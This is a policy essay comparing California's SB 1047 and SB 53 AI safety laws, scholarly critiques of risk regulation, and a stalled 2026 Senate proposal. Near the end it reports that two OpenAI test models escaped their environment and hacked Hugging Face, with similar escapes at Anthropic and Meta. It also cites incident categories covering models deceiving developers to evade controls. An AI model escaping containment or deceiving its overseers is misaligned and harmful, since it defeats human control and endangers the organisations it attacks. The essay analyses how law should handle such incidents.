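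A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its security for model weights. The developer can change the framework but must publish any major change within 30 days and explain it.

| Part of the obligation | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 1047, final version, August 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
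| Who owes it | Developers of models above the computing and cost thresholds | The same | Developers above the computing threshold with over $500 million in revenue |
| What triggers it | Plans to train such a model, unless the developer claims an exemption | Plans to train such a model, with more duties before release | Training a model above the threshold, with a report due at each release |
| What standard applies | "Reasonable assurance" against hazardous capabilities or unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care," and no release if the risk is unreasonable | The developer's own published framework |
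| Who judges | The developer certifies compliance to a state agency, and the attorney general can sue | An outside auditor reports every year, and the attorney general can sue | The attorney general can sue |
| What follows a breach | A fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power, then 30% | The same fines, but only after harm or an imminent threat, and court orders at any time | A fine of up to $1 million |

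The fines differ greatly for an expensive model. Under SB 1047, the calculation for a first violation was:

maximum fine = cost of the computing power used in training × 10%

For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, that is $20 million, or $60 million for a later violation. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.5% of that training cost.

When each company's own framework is the legal standard, a company that promises more can break the law more easily. Suppose one developer promises four weeks of outside testing for every model but allows only two. Another promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate" and never arranges any. The first has broken the law, but the second probably hasn't, even though its models have had less testing. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise clients to promise little. The prospect of public criticism gives developers a reason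 to promise more, because anyone can read and compare the frameworks.

SB 53 is closer than SB 1047 to what Anthropic had requested in 2024, with one large exception.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Let companies decide what their protocols contain | Partly, but protocols had to meet the reasonable care standard | Yes, within the listed subjects |
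| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents | No | Yes, but 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower provisions | No | Yes |
| After a catastrophe, judge the developer's care partly by its protocol | Yes | No such provision |

These matches don't prove that Anthropic wrote SB 53, because other companies also wanted a lighter law and Newsom's working group had recommended focusing on transparency. The last row matters most. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic warned that with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak practices and face "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval." A year later, it endorsed SB 53 and praised the bill for using disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates." The new law relied on transparency and a modest fine, without the stronger incentive that Anthropic had called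 essential.

On August 11, 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote to Newsom (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). According to PYMNTS, the letter proposed that California presume companies comply with its rules if they have signed the EU's code of practice. SB 53 contains a narrower version. California's emergency services office, which receives the incident reports, can recognize federal rules that are at least as strict, but not the European code.

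### The case against regulating by risk

Kaminski objects to risk regulation whichever of her four models a legislature uses. She argues that calling the harms of AI "risks" is a choice with predictable consequences.

Risk regulation usually assumes that people will use the technology. Kaminski borrows the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin's word "techno-correctionist" for laws meant to fix a system rather than decide whether anyone should use it. For example, a developer that must assess and reduce the risks of a hiring tool has already decided to sell it.

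Risk regulation also works best on harms that officials can count. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, depends partly on the number of casualties or the cost of the damage from a single incident. A model that wrongly rejected 100,000 job applicants would not meet this definition, however much they lost. Kaminski adds that the people such laws overlook tend to be already marginalized.

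Her third point is that the language of risk can make a policy choice look technical. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Setting a threshold takes scientific knowledge, but the company is also deciding, in a document that reads like engineering, how much danger the public should bear for the sake of a useful product.

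Finally, risk regulation seldom compensates the injured. A person who wins a negligence suit receives damages, and other companies learn from the case what to avoid. Victims receive none of the money from a fine under SB 53. Kaminski thinks the lighter forms of risk regulation now common in AI lack the "feedback loops" of such lawsuits, and that the regulated industry may gain control of attempts to add them.

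These are tendencies, and some laws depart from them. The EU AI Act bans certain uses outright. SB 1047 would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models and let the attorney general recover money damages, so Kaminski's first and last criticisms apply to it only in part. Those two provisions were also among its heaviest burdens on developers, and SB 53 contains neither. Kaminski's evidence is the text of AI laws and the record of risk regulation in fields such as environmental law. This makes her predictions credible, though in 2023 there was little experience with AI laws to test them against.

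Fry goes further and argues that risk categories reproduce existing inequality. In her view, someone has to decide which outcomes count as risks and how serious they are, and those decisions reflect prevailing ideas about whose interests matter most. The AI Act's rules on police use of live facial recognition involve this kind of judgment. The Act generally bans it in public places but makes exceptions for finding missing persons, preventing serious threats and identifying certain suspects. The exceptions may be sensible, but the harm falls on people the software misidentifies, who may have had little say in the rules.

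Fry argues from theory and policy documents, so she doesn't show that risk-based laws leave disadvantaged groups worse off than other laws would. The Act's high-risk list is some evidence against her, because it includes hiring, public benefits, policing and migration, where poor people and minorities have the most to fear from a bad system. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare errors and complaints across groups before and after such a law took effect.

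### What defenders can answer

One defense of modest duties is that they can pass and survive, while ambitious ones may produce no law. SB 53 passed with far less opposition than its predecessor, SB 1047, and Newsom signed it. Anthropic had made this argument in 2024, when it blamed much of the hostility to SB 1047 on burdens that did little to prevent catastrophes. But two bills are a small sample, and much else changed between them, including the release of the working group's report and Anthropic's shift from hesitant to definite support. Passing a law also doesn't show that anyone can enforce it well.

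Legislators can strengthen a modest law later. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had supported only after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September it endorsed four more California bills, including one that would require independent risk assessments and another on standards for AI auditors (Nair, 2026). This supports the case for starting with a modest law, although it took an alarming incident to change the company's position. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) thought tougher duties could also create a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller rivals.

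Defenders also say that regulators know too little to write detailed rules. Anthropic told Newsom that AI companies were better placed than most others to find out which precautions work. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but California's working group agreed that the leading developers had the fullest information about their models. But the group also compared AI developers with the tobacco companies that hid what they knew about cancer, and concluded that developers should have to share their knowledge with policymakers and outside experts. The companies' expertise is therefore a good reason to let them design tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone whether the results are good enough.

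The third reply is that companies disclose more when the law protects them. If every admitted accident led to damages, a company's lawyers would tell its engineers to write down less. SB 53 therefore keeps incident reports out of California's public records and excuses reasonable, honest mistakes in public statements.

The best recent evidence on whether strict liability discourages disclosure is hard to interpret. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI revealed the incident itself, although SB 53 did not require it to. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days. These companies might have kept quiet under strict liability. But Hugging Face could have revealed the hack first, and nobody knows how many incidents companies have not revealed. Lawsuits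 can also bring out information, because courts can order companies to hand over documents they would not otherwise publish.

### Rights, licenses and a duty of care

Legislators could use other terms, and each would set a different rule for cases where nobody is sure whether a model is safe. For example, a company might want to release a model after tests gave ambiguous results about whether it could help someone make biological weapons.

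| Approach | Can the company release the model? |
|---|---|
| Published framework, as in SB 53 | Yes, if its own rules allow it and it publishes a summary of its assessment |
| Duty of care | Yes, if it took reasonable precautions and can show this when asked |
| Government power to block | Yes, unless the government stops it |
| Licensing | Not until the government approves |
| Individual rights | Yes, but people whom the model affects may have claims afterward |

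Rights are better suited than risk regulation to harms that fall on individuals. A job applicant with a right to challenge an automated rejection can use it even if the employer's risk assessment was excellent, and she doesn't need to show that many others were harmed. Kaminski points out that the GDPR combines such rights with risk regulation. But people can use these rights only if they know that a system has affected them and have time to complain. Rights are also a poor way to prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic, because people can't know in advance that they will be victims.

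Under licensing, developers can't release a model until officials approve it, so the model stays off the market if officials are slow or the tests are inconclusive. This is a strong safeguard if the officials are competent, but an expensive delay if they aren't. If officials have only the power to block a model, developers can release it unless officials intervene, so a slow or understaffed agency lets dangerous models through.

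In September 2026, US senators were discussing a proposal that combined these approaches. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that it would create a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. States would no longer be able to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, and those laws might include parts of SB 53.

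Three days later, Rozen added that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable." Senators had not yet published any text (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so these details come from aides, lobbyists and other people close to the talks. President Trump suggested that existing law was enough. By September 29, the talks had stalled and the committee had ruled out action before the November election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

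The Senate's standard sounds much like the reasonable care in SB 1047, but the Senate proposal would have given the government more power over developers. Under SB 1047, a developer would have hired its own auditor, and the attorney general would have had to persuade a court to stop a release. Under the Senate proposal, government auditors could have tested the model and officials could have blocked it, and the developer would have had to go to court to challenge that decision.

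### The word or the enforcement?

This comparison suggests that enforcement matters more than wording, and two other comparisons support that. NIST's AI framework and the EU's code of practice are both voluntary. NIST's framework carries no penalty for companies that ignore it, but a company that ignores the EU code must still show that it obeys the AI Act or risk a fine. The Seoul commitments and California's SB 53 both call for developers to publish a safety framework. Companies that missed the Seoul deadline faced criticism, while a large developer that publishes nothing under SB 53 faces a fine.

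The drafting history of SB 1047 is of limited help here. Legislators changed "assurance" to "care" in the same summer that they dropped the state agency and restricted the fines, so any difference in how developers would have behaved could have come from those other changes. Because the bill was vetoed, there was no chance to observe how developers would have responded to it.

In other pairs, the wording makes the difference. Good faith can protect both a company that makes a financial forecast and a website that removes a post, but only the SEC's rule on forecasts also explicitly requires a reasonable basis. That extra requirement can change who wins, even with the same judge and the same evidence.

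The incident at Hugging Face shows how a law's wording can leave a state unable to enforce it. Both California bills required developers to report safety incidents. Under the final version of SB 1047, these included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI might well have had to report the escape within 72 hours. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Legislators had narrowed some of SB 53's categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" as a concession to the bill's opponents. California had an office to receive the report and an attorney general who could seek a fine, but the escape fell outside SB 53's definition. In August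 2026, OpenAI asked legislators to extend the law to models still in training or testing.
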